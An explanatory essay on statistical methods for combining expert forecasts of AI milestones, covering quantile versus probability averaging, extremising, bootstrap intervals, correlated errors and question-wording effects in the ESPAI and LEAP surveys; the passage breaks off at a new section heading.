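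One way to narrow a combined forecast is to average quantiles, meaning the years (or other quantities) that forecasters give at each probability, instead of averaging probabilities. Lichtendahl and colleagues proved in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013) that this gives the same mean but a lower variance. It was also more accurate in their data on economists' forecasts of growth and inflation. The theorem doesn't help with the ESPAI, because both methods give a mean that is thousands of years away. Averaging quantiles can also leave the result too wide, even when the individual forecasts are well behaved. In an example with three interchangeable forecasters from *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024), the expected variance is about 4.2 for averaged probabilities and 3.5 for averaged quantiles, while the actual squared error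 is only 2.8.

The evidence from other fields is mixed. Taylor and Meng describe studies of electricity prices, some favouring one method and some the other, and a study of wave heights that found no real difference. They also cite Roger Cooke and others, who used many studies of expert judgment and found that averaging probabilities was noticeably more accurate, because averaging quantiles often gave forecasts that were too narrow. Cooke's evidence seems the most relevant to a survey of researchers, since the economists forecast quantities every few months and then see the actual figures published.

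Another option is to drop the outlying forecasts before averaging, as Jose and colleagues propose in *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (2014). Removing the lowest and highest forecasts narrows the average, and removing the central ones widens it. Trimming as far as possible from both ends leaves the median. For example, dropping Ana's 2% and Carla's 95% leaves only Ben's 30%. Hora and colleagues found that, for calibrated and independent experts, the median is still too wide but better calibrated than the mean.

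### Pushing forecasts away from 50%

If an average is too cautious, an analyst can push it towards 0% or 100%, which forecasters call extremising. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

which raises the odds to the power a. In the example with two clues, a = 2 turns the average of 80% into the correct 94%.

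Their two reasons for extremising affect the three rules differently. The first is random error near the ends of the scale. Suppose the evidence supports 95%, and three people who all understand it type 99%, 95% and 78%. There is far more room for error below 95% than above it, so the mean falls to 91%, but the median and the geometric mean of odds stay at 95%. The second reason, which affects all three rules, is that sensible people give less extreme forecasts when they know they lack information that others have. Baron and colleagues proposed it after they were surprised to find that extremising improved even the median in their study of forecasts about world events.

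Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested a rule that averages the log odds of the forecasts and then extremises the result, which moves it further from 50%. On predictions of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts, the rule did better than several widely used methods.

Extremising the published HLMI curve would leave the 50% date unchanged, because odds of 1 to 1 stay 1 to 1 when raised to any power. The rest of the curve would change a lot. With a = 2.5, the value Baron and colleagues use for illustration, the chance of HLMI by 2031 would fall from 20% to 3%, and the chance by 2110 would rise from 80% to 97%.

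Extremising would be hard to justify for the ESPAI. The formula treats 50% as the natural answer for someone who knows nothing. That makes sense for a question with two outcomes, but such a person has no reason to give HLMI a 50% chance by 2031. The gain from extremising also depends on people having different evidence. If the two experts in the earlier example had seen the same clue, the right answer would be 80%, and extremising would make it worse. AI researchers read many of the same papers and had all just watched the launch of ChatGPT. Baron and colleagues themselves later found cases where the best value of a was below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were too extreme. The same may well be true of ESPAI respondents who typed 0% or 100%.

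### Describing opinion or predicting the date

The best rule depends on whether the combined curve is meant to predict the outcome or describe expert opinion. When the two experts with separate clues both say 80%, a good prediction is 94%, but that figure is false as a description of what they think, because neither believes it. Extremising can therefore only be a method of prediction, and the geometric mean of odds is also hard to interpret as a description of opinion.

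As a description of the responses, the median is easy for most readers to understand, since half of the respondents' curves are above it and half are below it in any year. Taking the median probability in each year gives the same curve as taking the median year at each probability, so an analyst can also say that half of the curves have reached 50% by the median date without specifying which method was used. But neither the median nor the mean shows the two FAOL clusters, so readers need to see the spread of answers to know what researchers think about FAOL in 2090.

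The usual advice for prediction is to test the rules on past forecasts and keep the one that did best. Taylor and Meng think the data should decide where possible. Nobody can run that test for HLMI or FAOL, so the choice depends on judgments about the respondents. If they are well calibrated and have different evidence, the mean is too wide and the median is a modest improvement. If they are overconfident and share most of their evidence, the mean's extra width is useful. The many answers near 0% and 100% make the second case more plausible, which is a reason to prefer the mean for prediction, though not a strong one.

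Adamczewski has "very low" confidence in the median and describes the mean as a reasonable option. The proof shows that the median has its convenient property, but it doesn't show how accurate the median is.

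## Confidence intervals, disagreement and individual uncertainty

Charts of AI forecasts usually have a shaded band around the combined curve. The band can represent any of three quantities, and readers who mistake one for another can be wrong by decades:

- *Sampling error* is how far the combined curve would move if chance had put different people of the same kind in the sample.
- *Disagreement* is how far apart the respondents' forecasts are.
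- *Individual uncertainty* is how unsure each respondent is.

### Three kinds of spread

Suppose 1,600 experts forecast the arrival of HLMI. Half centre their forecasts on 2040 and half on 2080, and each forecast is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 10 years, which measures individual uncertainty. Every expert's central date is 20 years from the average of 2060, so the standard deviation of the central dates, which measures disagreement, is 20 years.

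Averaging everyone's probabilities gives a combined forecast that includes both kinds of spread. The squares of the two standard deviations add up:

√(20² + 10²) = √500 ≈ 22 years.

The sampling error is much smaller. The average of the central dates has a standard error of

20 / √1,600 = 0.5 years,

so its 95% confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors each way, runs from 2059 to 2061. None of the 1,600 experts has a central date within 19 years of that interval. With 160,000 experts the standard error would fall to 0.05 years, but the experts would disagree as much as before and each would be just as unsure.

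Published charts and summaries use all of these quantities. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys 339 experts every month, shows disagreement by charting the 10th to 90th percentiles of its experts' median forecasts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the lines "are not confidence intervals". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a range for individual uncertainty instead. In April and May 2026, LEAP's experts gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These dates assume that it arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. The range from 2039 to 2065 describes how unsure a typical expert is, and it would not necessarily widen if experts disagreed more with each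 other.

The ESPAI papers also chart each milestone as a bar running from the year the combined curve reaches 25% to the year it reaches 75%. These bars mix disagreement with individual uncertainty. Grace and colleagues note under the 2023 chart that the bars do not show "estimation uncertainty".

Murphy and colleagues found that, across the questions that let experts express uncertainty, 49% of the variation in the combined forecasts came from individual uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. Experts disagreed sharply on some questions. For example, a quarter of them expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%.

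The answers to the ESPAI's fixed-probabilities questions, which Adamczewski tabulates, allow a rough version of the same calculation:

| | Median answers for a 10% and a 90% chance | Middle 70% of answers for a 50% chance | Share of variation due to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5 and 50 years | 7 to 50 years | 53% |
| FAOL | 40 and 100 years | 20 to 200 years | 91% |

The last column assumes that both kinds of spread are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, where going from 5 years to 10 counts the same as going from 50 to 100. An 80% range then covers 2.56 standard deviations and a 70% range covers 2.07. For HLMI, the standard deviation is ln(50/5) / 2.56 = 0.90 for individual uncertainty and ln(50/7) / 2.07 = 0.95 for disagreement. Squaring these gives the variances, and disagreement makes up 53% of the total variance.

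The calculation is crude, partly because the median answers for 10% and 90% may come from different people, but the difference between the two questions is too large for that crudeness to explain. On HLMI, individual researchers' uncertainty was about as large as the disagreement between them. On FAOL, a typical respondent was fairly confident, but others were just as confident of very different dates.

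### The bootstrap

The band in the ESPAI papers' main charts shows sampling error. The analysts estimate it with the bootstrap, which imitates running the survey again by redrawing people from the sample they already have. For HLMI in 2023 it works like this:

1. Start with the 1,714 fitted curves.
2. Pick 1,714 curves at random, putting each one back before picking the next. Some curves come up several times, and about 37% don't come up at all.
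3. Average the picked curves at each year to get a new combined curve.
4. Do this many times. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues did it 10,000 times.
5. For each year, sort the 10,000 probabilities and discard the lowest 250 and the highest 250. The rest span the 95% interval for that year.

The bootstrap must redraw whole respondents, keeping each person's three answers together, because someone who gives a late date for a 10% chance will usually give late dates for 50% and 90% too. Redrawing the answers separately would treat 1,714 people as 5,142, which could make the interval too narrow by a factor of up to √3, or about 1.7. The same mistake could occur with Adamczewski's pooled forecast, which gives FAOL equal weight by resampling its 774 answers to match the number for HLMI. Anyone bootstrapping that forecast should redraw the original respondents before this resampling, or each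 FAOL respondent will count as more than two people.

For an average of probabilities, there is a limit to how wide the interval can be. The standard deviation of a set of probabilities is at most 50 percentage points, which happens when half the people say 0% and the other half say 100%. With n respondents, the 95% interval therefore extends at most

1.96 × 50 / √n = 98 / √n

percentage points each way.

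| Forecast | Answers | Largest possible margin |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2023 | 1,714 | ±2.4 points |
| FAOL, 2023 | 774 | ±3.5 points |
| HLMI, 2022 | 461 | ±4.6 points |
| One task, 2023 | about 250 | ±6.2 points |
| Smallest group for a milestone, 2016 | 24 | ±20 points |

The band for HLMI was visibly thinner in 2023 than in 2022. If people disagreed equally in both years, the larger sample alone would have roughly halved its width. Grace and colleagues say in their caption that the reason is the sample size, "not respondents' predictions converging".

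A small margin in probability can correspond to a large margin in years. The combined HLMI curve takes 63 years to rise from 50% to 80%, and it rises fastest at the start, so 2.4 points correspond to at most five years on the late side. The FAOL curve takes more than 700 years to make the same rise, so 3.5 points correspond to at least seven years on the late side and possibly several decades.

The sampling error also depends on how the analyst combines the forecasts. In the example with 1,600 experts, three reasonable summaries of the same answers have very different intervals:

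| Summary | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the central dates | 2060 | 2059 to 2061 |
| Year the averaged curve reaches 50% | 2060 | 2056 to 2064 |
| Median of the central dates | 2060 | 2040 to 2080 |

The averaged curve is nearly flat around 2060 because few experts expect HLMI then, so a small change in probability moves the 50% date by several years. The median is far less stable, because nearly every redraw contains slightly more of one group than the other, and the median jumps to the larger group's date. Even a sample of 160,000 experts would give the same interval if it were also split exactly in half.

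The bootstrap can be used with almost any method of combining forecasts. Zhang and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's forecasts in 2019, then used the medians of the shape and scale parameters to define a single gamma curve. They resampled the respondents 10,000 times to get an interval for that curve.

### What the interval leaves out

A bootstrap interval accounts only for random variation in sampling people like the respondents. The software chose at random which respondents saw the HLMI question, so the interval is a fair guide to what all 2,778 would have answered. It is a little too wide for that purpose because 1,714 of them did answer.

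The interval leaves out nonresponse bias, because every redraw picks only from the people who responded. It also leaves out the effects of the questionnaire and the analysis, because the wording, the family of curves and the method of combining the curves stay the same in every redraw. In 2023, the two question formats gave 50% dates for HLMI that were 17 years apart, a gap several times the sampling error.

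### Showing the central half

Adamczewski replaced the chart's bootstrap band with one that runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile of respondents' curves in each year. For the pooled HLMI and FAOL forecast, this band runs from 1% to 60% in 2048, when the median curve is at 20%, and from 25% to 100% in 2103, when the median is at 80%.

The edges of the band don't follow individual respondents' curves, and a respondent can be inside the band in 2048 but outside it in 2103. The band shows both the range of probabilities for a given year and the range of years for a given probability, because the proof that the median probability and the median year give the same curve also works for other percentiles. The upper edge is at 60% in 2048, so a quarter of respondents give at least a 60% chance by then, and the same quarter expect the chance to reach 60% by 2048.

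Adamczewski also drew bands holding the middle 70%, 80% and 95% of respondents, and found that the middle half was the widest band that was still informative. In the raw answers on the chance of HLMI within 40 years, 15% of the fixed-years group gave 10% or less and another 15% gave 95% or more, so even the middle 70% of answers spans 85 percentage points. The 95% band leaves out only the most extreme 2.5% of respondents at each end, so in most years it runs from close to 0% to close to 100%.

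Such a band would be correct, but readers would learn from it only that nearly every possible view is held by somebody. The central half is more useful because it shows how the more typical answers change over time. However, it leaves out half of the respondents, and a reader who assumes that it covers 95% will think the field agrees much more than it does. Labelling the band "middle half of respondents" on the chart itself would help.

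The band reflects differences in question wording as well as disagreement between people, because respondents answered different versions of the question. Adamczewski acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of divided.

Adamczewski dropped the bootstrap band because the ESPAI's samples are large, so sampling error in the mean is small and of secondary importance. Adamczewski writes that the earlier analysts clearly understood what their band measured, but that some casual readers may not have. A narrow band around a curve looks like agreement, so the central half is the better choice for a chart aimed at the public.

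However, the argument that sampling error is small applies to the mean, and Adamczewski's forecast uses the median. The median can be much less stable when opinion splits into clusters, as it does for FAOL around 2080 and 2100. For the pooled forecast the problem seems modest, at least in 2048. The pooled sample has about 2,500 answers, and weighting the two questions equally reduces its effective size to about 2,100. The 95% interval for the median then runs from about the 48th to the 52nd percentile of respondents. If their probabilities are spread evenly between the quartiles of 1%, 20% and 60%, the interval is roughly 18% to 23%. For FAOL alone, with 774 answers and two clusters, the interval could be far wider, and only running the bootstrap would show how wide.

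Readers also need the sampling error whenever they compare two curves. In the 2023 results, the breakdown of HLMI forecasts by citations has 53 to 63 people in each group, so each group's average could be off by as much as 12 to 13 points. Without an interval, a reader might mistake a gap between two curves for a real difference of opinion. One solution is to shade the central half, add thin lines for the bootstrap interval, and label both. Another is to state the sampling error in the caption.

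### Small expert panels

In a small panel, sampling error can be as important as disagreement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Grace and colleagues quote each group's median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, with bootstrapped 95% intervals:

| Group | Median | 95% interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
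|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% | 7.5 |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% | 20 |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% | 4 |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% | 7 |

The bootstrap intervals for the 88 superforecasters and the 15 general experts are about equally wide in relative terms. These intervals widen as answers become more spread out and narrow as the number of people grows, so the superforecasters probably disagreed more with one another than the experts did.

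When a panel has an odd number of members, the median of every bootstrap resample is an answer that somebody gave. With 15 people, the 95% interval runs roughly from the fourth-lowest answer to the fourth-highest, so one person changing their answer can move an end of the interval a long way. The bootstrap also can't account for opinions missing from the panel, which is a bigger problem with 15 people than with 1,714.

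The AI experts' median is eight times as high as the superforecasters'. On a logarithmic scale, that gap is about twice its standard error, which is usually enough to count as evidence of a real difference, though it doesn't establish which group is closer to the truth. The two groups' confidence intervals overlap between 0.49% and 0.75%, but for both true medians to lie in that range, the superforecasters' estimate would have to be too low and the AI experts' too high.

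In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the groups also still disagreed after exchanging arguments for four months. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither specialists nor superforecasters changed the other group's views much. Recruiting more people to each group would have given more precise estimates of two medians that were still far apart.

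The same tournament produced another set of figures that are easy to confuse with these. Participants forecast when an AI system would pass a two-hour Turing test and three other tests of ability. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the results with what the table calls a "90% confidence interval":

| Group | People | Median date | Published range |
|---|---|---|---|
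| Superforecasters | 32 to 34 | 2060 | 2035 to 2120 |
| All experts | 23 to 24 | 2046 | 2029 to 2097 |
| Experts on AI | 9 | 2046 | 2029 to 2100 |

These ranges come from the forecasters' own 5th and 95th percentiles, so they show individual uncertainty. If they showed sampling error, the range for 9 people should be about 1.6 times as wide as the range for 24, assuming equal disagreement within each group, but the two ranges are 71 and 68 years wide. The ranges don't measure how precisely 9 people can represent AI experts.

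### Errors that respondents share

Grace and colleagues point out that an average of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate even when the individual predictions are poor. Averaging helps because some people guess too early and others too late, so their errors cancel, but it doesn't remove an error that everyone makes.

Suppose that each expert's error has a standard deviation of σ, and that the errors of any two experts have a correlation of c. The average of n forecasts then has an error with a variance of

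σ² × [1 + (n − 1) × c] / n.

If the errors were independent, the average of k forecasts would have a variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal shows how many independent forecasts the n correlated ones are worth:

k = n / [1 + (n − 1) × c].

With 1,714 experts and a correlation of 0.1, k is 1,714 / 172.3, or about ten.

| Correlation between errors | 100 experts are worth | 1,714 experts are worth | Most that any number can be worth |
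|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,714 | no limit |
| 0.01 | 50 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, but if it is about right, the average forecast of 100 experts is nearly as accurate as the average of 1,714. Either is about as accurate as the average of ten independent forecasts, which is much better than a single forecast. Nearly all of the benefit of averaging comes from the first few dozen people.

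The bootstrap can't detect errors that experts share. Suppose each expert's error has a standard deviation of 20 years, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.1. The shared part of the error then has a standard deviation of √0.1 × 20 = 6.3 years, and the individual part has one of √0.9 × 20 = 19 years. Averaging 1,714 forecasts reduces the individual part to 19 / √1,714, or just under half a year, but leaves the shared part at 6.3 years. A shared error moves every forecast by the same amount, so it doesn't change the differences between respondents, which the bootstrap uses to estimate uncertainty. The bootstrap would therefore give a standard error of about half a year, when the true one is more than six years.

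An analyst can't estimate the correlation between respondents' errors from one survey's answers about HLMI, because the outcome isn't known yet. That would require many forecasts by the same people on questions whose outcomes are now known. The correlation is probably above zero, because respondents share much of their evidence and answer the same questionnaire. Comparing survey rounds gives some indication of the size of the shared error. The combined 50% date for HLMI was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, so at least one of these estimates must be more than six years from the date HLMI arrives, whenever that is. Both samples were too large for chance to explain an error of that size.

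If shared error is the main problem, who takes the survey matters more than how many do. Adding another 1,714 authors from the same venues would double the sample but leave it equivalent to about ten independent forecasts. Adding 1,714 people whose errors were unrelated to the authors' would raise that to about twenty, although such people may be hard to find among those who know enough about AI to answer.

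## How question wording changes the forecast

The wording of a question can push everyone's answers in the same direction. The ESPAI randomly assigns people to different versions of a question, which lets researchers detect this. When two versions that ask the same thing in substance produce different answers, survey researchers call the difference a framing effect.

The 2023 survey has two large contrasts in wording. Respondents asked fixed-years questions put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, while those asked fixed-probabilities questions put it 17 years away. The published date of 2047, 24 years after the survey, combines the two groups. The other contrast is the 69-year gap between the 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL. Figures that Grace and colleagues give for earlier rounds imply gaps of 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022, so the 2023 sample alone doesn't explain the gap.

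### The effect in the raw answers

Both contrasts are visible before anyone fits a curve. These are the median answers from 2023, as Adamczewski tabulates them, arranged by the number of years ahead:

| Years ahead | HLMI, fixed probabilities | HLMI, fixed years | FAOL, fixed probabilities | FAOL, fixed years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | | | |
| 10 | | 10% | | 0% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% | | 2% |
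| 40 | | 50% | 10% | |
| 50 | 90% | | | 10% |
| 70 | | | 50% | |
| 100 | | | 90% | |

Question format changed the HLMI forecast. The median probability and the median year trace the same curve, so all six HLMI points would lie on one rising line if format made no difference. Instead, the group asked for years gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance, while the fixed-years group gave a median of 30% for 20 years ahead and 50% for 40. The gap between HLMI and FAOL is wider still. On the fixed-years form, the median forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years and a 10% chance of FAOL within 50.

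The six FAOL medians fit on one curve only because the fixed-years form stops at 50 years, before most respondents think FAOL is likely. The format affects the answers of respondents who expect FAOL sooner. On the fixed-probabilities form, 15% of respondents gave FAOL at least a 50% chance within 20 years. If format made no difference, about 15% of the fixed-years group would have done the same, but the answer 15% of the way down from that group's highest was 30%.

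Question format also affects forecasts for ordinary jobs. For retail salespeople, the median answer on the fixed-years form was a 50% chance by 2043, while about 85% of people answering the other form gave an earlier date for a 50% chance.

### Why fixed years produce later dates

One possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. On the fixed-probabilities form, respondents estimate when HLMI will be 90% likely, a wording that suggests it will be at some point. Someone who doubts this has to enter "never" or a very large number, whereas on the fixed-years form they can enter 10%. People with no firm view may also choose round numbers, such as 20 years on one form or 30% on the other, without noticing that the two imply different forecasts.

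This is plausible, but the ESPAI can't confirm it, because everyone with the same form and milestone sees the same numbers. A simple test would be to ask some people in the fixed-years group about 5, 10 and 20 years ahead, and others about 20, 50 and 100. Both groups would then give a probability for 20 years. If anchoring affects the answers, that probability should be higher in the first group, where 20 years is the longest horizon.

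Misreading the question explains a little of the effect. The cleaning rules can't catch everyone who divides 100% between the three periods on the fixed-years form. If one in ten of the remaining answers for 20 years ahead were 20 points too low for this reason, the average would fall by two points, whereas the medians for that date are 20 points apart.

### Tasks and occupations

Anchoring on the numbers in the form can't explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL. The fixed-probabilities form offers 10%, 50% and 90% for both, yet the median date for a 50% chance is 20 years away for HLMI and 70 years away for FAOL. But the questions differ in several other ways at once, so random assignment shows only that these differences together change the forecast.

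Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. It is possible to work out how much this would have to matter. Suppose HLMI and FAOL are the same event, and a disruption with probability d would prevent it for the whole period. Then

chance of FAOL = (1 − d) × chance of HLMI.

The mean answers on the fixed-years form were 55% for HLMI within 40 years and 25% for FAOL within 50. For the instruction alone to explain this gap, d would have to be 1 − 25/55, or about 55%, and higher still if both answers were for 50 years, because HLMI is more likely within 50 years than within 40. Respondents would have to think, on average, that a war or other disaster will more likely than not keep science from automating all work for half a century. Few AI researchers can believe that, so the instruction probably explains only a small part of the gap.

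The job questions that come before FAOL are a stronger candidate explanation. Someone who has just said that one of the last jobs to be automated will take 80 years to reach a 50% chance of being automatable can't consistently give an earlier date for all jobs. Someone answering the HLMI question could also look for the hardest task, but nothing prompts them to.

Thinking through a list of jobs also makes "all" seem harder to satisfy. Suppose ten difficult jobs each have an independent 90% chance of being automatable by 2070. The chance that all ten will be is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. A respondent who pictures one very capable machine may not consider how these chances combine. If so, FAOL would be the more carefully considered forecast, since "every task" also includes the hardest ones. But naming a difficult job may also lead respondents to give it too much weight.

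Grace and colleagues estimated the date in a third way. They asked respondents how much of the progress towards human-level performance in their own area had happened since they started working in it, then extrapolated that rate. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. Like the HLMI question, this method doesn't require anyone to think of the hardest job. But it covers one research area at a time and ignores any acceleration, so it can't show whether the HLMI or the FAOL answer is better.

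The words "task" and "occupation" may also bring different things to mind. A task sounds bounded, like summarising a document, while an occupation suggests responsibility, physical work and dealing with other people. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may see the two as less closely connected than the definitions suggest. The definition of FAOL blurs the distinction, because it refers to building machines for any occupation "to carry out the task".

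The job questions look to me like too strong a cue to ignore, but better evidence would be cheap to get.

A future survey could vary the definition, the job questions and the instruction independently, which makes eight versions. If it received 2,488 usable answers, as many as there were on HLMI and FAOL in 2023, each comparison would be between two groups of about 1,244 people. Chance would then rarely produce a difference of more than four percentage points, whereas the gap in the mean answers was 30 points.

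### One curve from two questions

Without adjustment, HLMI answers would make up 69% of Adamczewski's pooled forecast. Resampling the FAOL answers to match the number of HLMI answers makes each FAOL answer count about 2.2 times on average. If the resampling is with replacement, about 11% of the FAOL answers never appear and others appear several times. Giving every FAOL answer a weight of 2.2 would balance the two sets without adding random variation.

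The combined forecast depends on the weight given to each question. On the fixed-years form, the mean chance within 20 years was 35% for HLMI and 12% for FAOL. Equal weights give 23.5%, and weighting by the number of answers gives 28%. Equal weights are easier to defend, because the organisers decided how many people saw each question, so the number of answers is not evidence of which wording is better.

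The main argument for pooling is that the definitions are nearly equivalent, so the two questions can be treated as two measurements of one belief. Adamczewski also thinks that a single headline figure will spread whatever the analysts do, and that offering two lets readers pick the one they already believed. Pooling also has precedent, since earlier analysts always pooled the two formats in their headline results. Anyone who objects on principle to averaging across wordings would have to report two dates, 2040 and 2057, instead of 2047.

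Pooling across the two question formats gives less support than it seems to for pooling HLMI and FAOL, because the formats ask about the same event, while HLMI and FAOL may be different events in respondents' minds. If they are, the pooled curve is a forecast of neither. The curve also mixes forecasts that assume no disruption with forecasts that don't. And if one wording is misleading, pooling keeps half of its error. For example, if the job questions push FAOL answers 40 points too low for some year, the pooled mean would still be 20 points too low.

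The pooled forecast may also match nobody's view, though that is true of most averages. Adamczewski wants the separate results to remain available, and a pooled headline forecast is much easier to accept when both curves are shown beside it.

### Disagreement or no settled view

The framing effects imply that at least some respondents would have given a different forecast if they had been asked the question differently. A reader could conclude that experts lack fixed opinions about dates more than they disagree about them.

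A rough calculation suggests that wording accounts for a minority of the spread. Among people who had the same form, the log of the 50% date for HLMI has a variance of about 0.90. Switching forms doubles the typical date, from 20 years to 40. In a sample split evenly between the forms, this difference adds (ln 2 / 2)², or 0.12, to the variance, which is 12% of the total. When the HLMI and FAOL answers are combined, with typical dates of 20 and 70 years, the choice of question accounts for about 27% of the spread by the same method.

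The rest is variation among people who answered identical questions. Some of it must be disagreement, but some could be guesswork that would change if the same people were asked again next week. With only one answer per person, the ESPAI can't distinguish the two.

In 2025 and again nine months later, LEAP asked some of its panelists to forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first forecast. This is limited evidence of stability, because one point is a large difference on a scale where most answers are close together. If people's forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.8 and their second answers were unrelated to their first, 62% would still land within a point. Repeating a question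 also doesn't test whether different wording would change people's answers.

The most extreme wording effect in this field comes from a 2023 study that asked members of the public to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. Those asked for a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The study changed the examples and the answer format together, so it doesn't show which mattered.

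Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, doubts that this undermines the ESPAI's figures on extinction. Someone whose real estimate was one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if those answers were confused attempts at tiny numbers too. Grace adds that the result has appeared only once, and that the lower answers are not necessarily more reliable. The last point seems right, because mentioning a lightning strike also anchors respondents, pulling their answers towards small numbers.

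In forecasts of dates, the problem is mostly at the ends of the curve. A respondent who types 0% for FAOL within ten years could mean 1 in 200 or 1 in a million, a difference that matters mainly to an analyst who combines odds. The problem in the middle of the curve is milder. A researcher may firmly believe that HLMI is likely this century but have no probability in mind for 2043 until asked for one.

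### The LEAP scenario question

In late 2025, a dispute about LEAP raised a different problem. Respondents may not have answered the question they were asked. Murphy and colleagues had described three scenarios for the end of 2030. Under slow progress, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Under rapid progress, it writes prize-worthy novels and outperforms any human software engineer. Moderate progress lies between the two.

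The question asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for the state of AI. The average expert's answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. Murphy and colleagues reported these figures as the average expert's probability for each scenario, as did *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute's announcement of the results.

Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. A forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't give him a 55% chance of winning the election. The blogger titotal took up the argument in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* and separated three questions that the report had conflated: how likely rapid progress is, how likely the panel is to choose "rapid"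 most often, and what share of the panel will choose it. LEAP asked what share would choose "rapid", but a footnote described the question as how likely "rapid" was to be the most common choice, and the main text reported the answers as the likelihood of rapid progress.

The size of the error depends on how far people trust the panel. Let p be someone's probability of rapid progress. Let a be the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid, and b the share that would choose it anyway. The expected share is

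s = p × a + (1 − p) × b, so p = (s − b) / (a − b).

An answer of 23% is therefore compatible with quite different beliefs:

| Panel choosing "rapid" if it is | Panel choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Implied chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 85% | 20% | 5% |
| 70% | 5% | 28% |

Bouchard imagines asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a volcano has erupted, and argues that someone who thinks an eruption 51% likely should answer 100%. That is correct if the scoring penalises the absolute size of the miss, but LEAP penalised its square, which makes the expected share, 51%, the best answer. Under that scoring, the institute's wording does recover a probability when the panel is sure to agree on the truth, but experts may well disagree in 2030 about which scenario has come true.

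This assumes that panelists did the calculation, and titotal doubts that many did. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what to estimate. One superforecaster, David Mathers, said he had misread it. If everyone had made the same mistake and given their own probability of rapid progress, the original report would have been accurate by accident. Nobody knows how many panelists misread the question, so the 23% has no clear interpretation.

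The institute corrected the wording in both the report and the announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". It defended the question itself, arguing that a forecast of "rapid progress" can be scored only if someone rules in 2030 on whether it happened, and that a vote of the panel supplies a ruling. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, also denied that the point had "any large effects on our results", since several pieces of evidence support each of the main findings. titotal accepted that the rest of the report stands, but noted that only a handful of its 18 questions concern AI progress in general. titotal would ask people directly for the probability of each scenario, then add a scorable question about the panel.

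Bouchard's original complaint was about anchoring. The slow scenario already includes household robots that can load a dishwasher, and respondents had no option for less progress than that. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers slower futures too, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. LEAP used only one version of the question, so either side could be right about how the wording affected the answers. The same author said that the institute was testing other framings within LEAP.

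The panel's vote also appears in LEAP's 2026 question about artificial general intelligence (AGI). This time the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. This wording removes the confusion between shares and probabilities, but experts could still forecast a later date for agreement than for AGI's arrival. In its headline, the institute leaves out the panel and says that most experts expect AGI before 2100. Its summary also defines AGI in two ways. The main text requires a system to beat the 90th percentile of human professionals, while a footnote requires it to beat the best human performance.

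## Varying the analyst's choices together

In the simplest kind of sensitivity analysis, an analyst changes one decision and keeps the rest fixed to see how much the forecast depends on it. Grace and colleagues did this by trying different ways of coding "never", and Adamczewski did it by fitting several families of curves to the same answers.

Changing one thing at a time can mislead, because the effect of one choice may depend on another. The raw 2023 answers from the fixed-years form show this without any fitted curves. These are the chances that respondents gave for the next 20 years:

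| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 34.7% | 30% |
| FAOL | 12.3% | 2% |

The median for HLMI is 4.7 percentage points lower than the mean, and the mean for FAOL is 22.4 points lower than the mean for HLMI. Adding these two differences predicts a median of 7.6% for FAOL, but the actual median is 2%, which an analyst would find only by making both changes together.

### Running every combination

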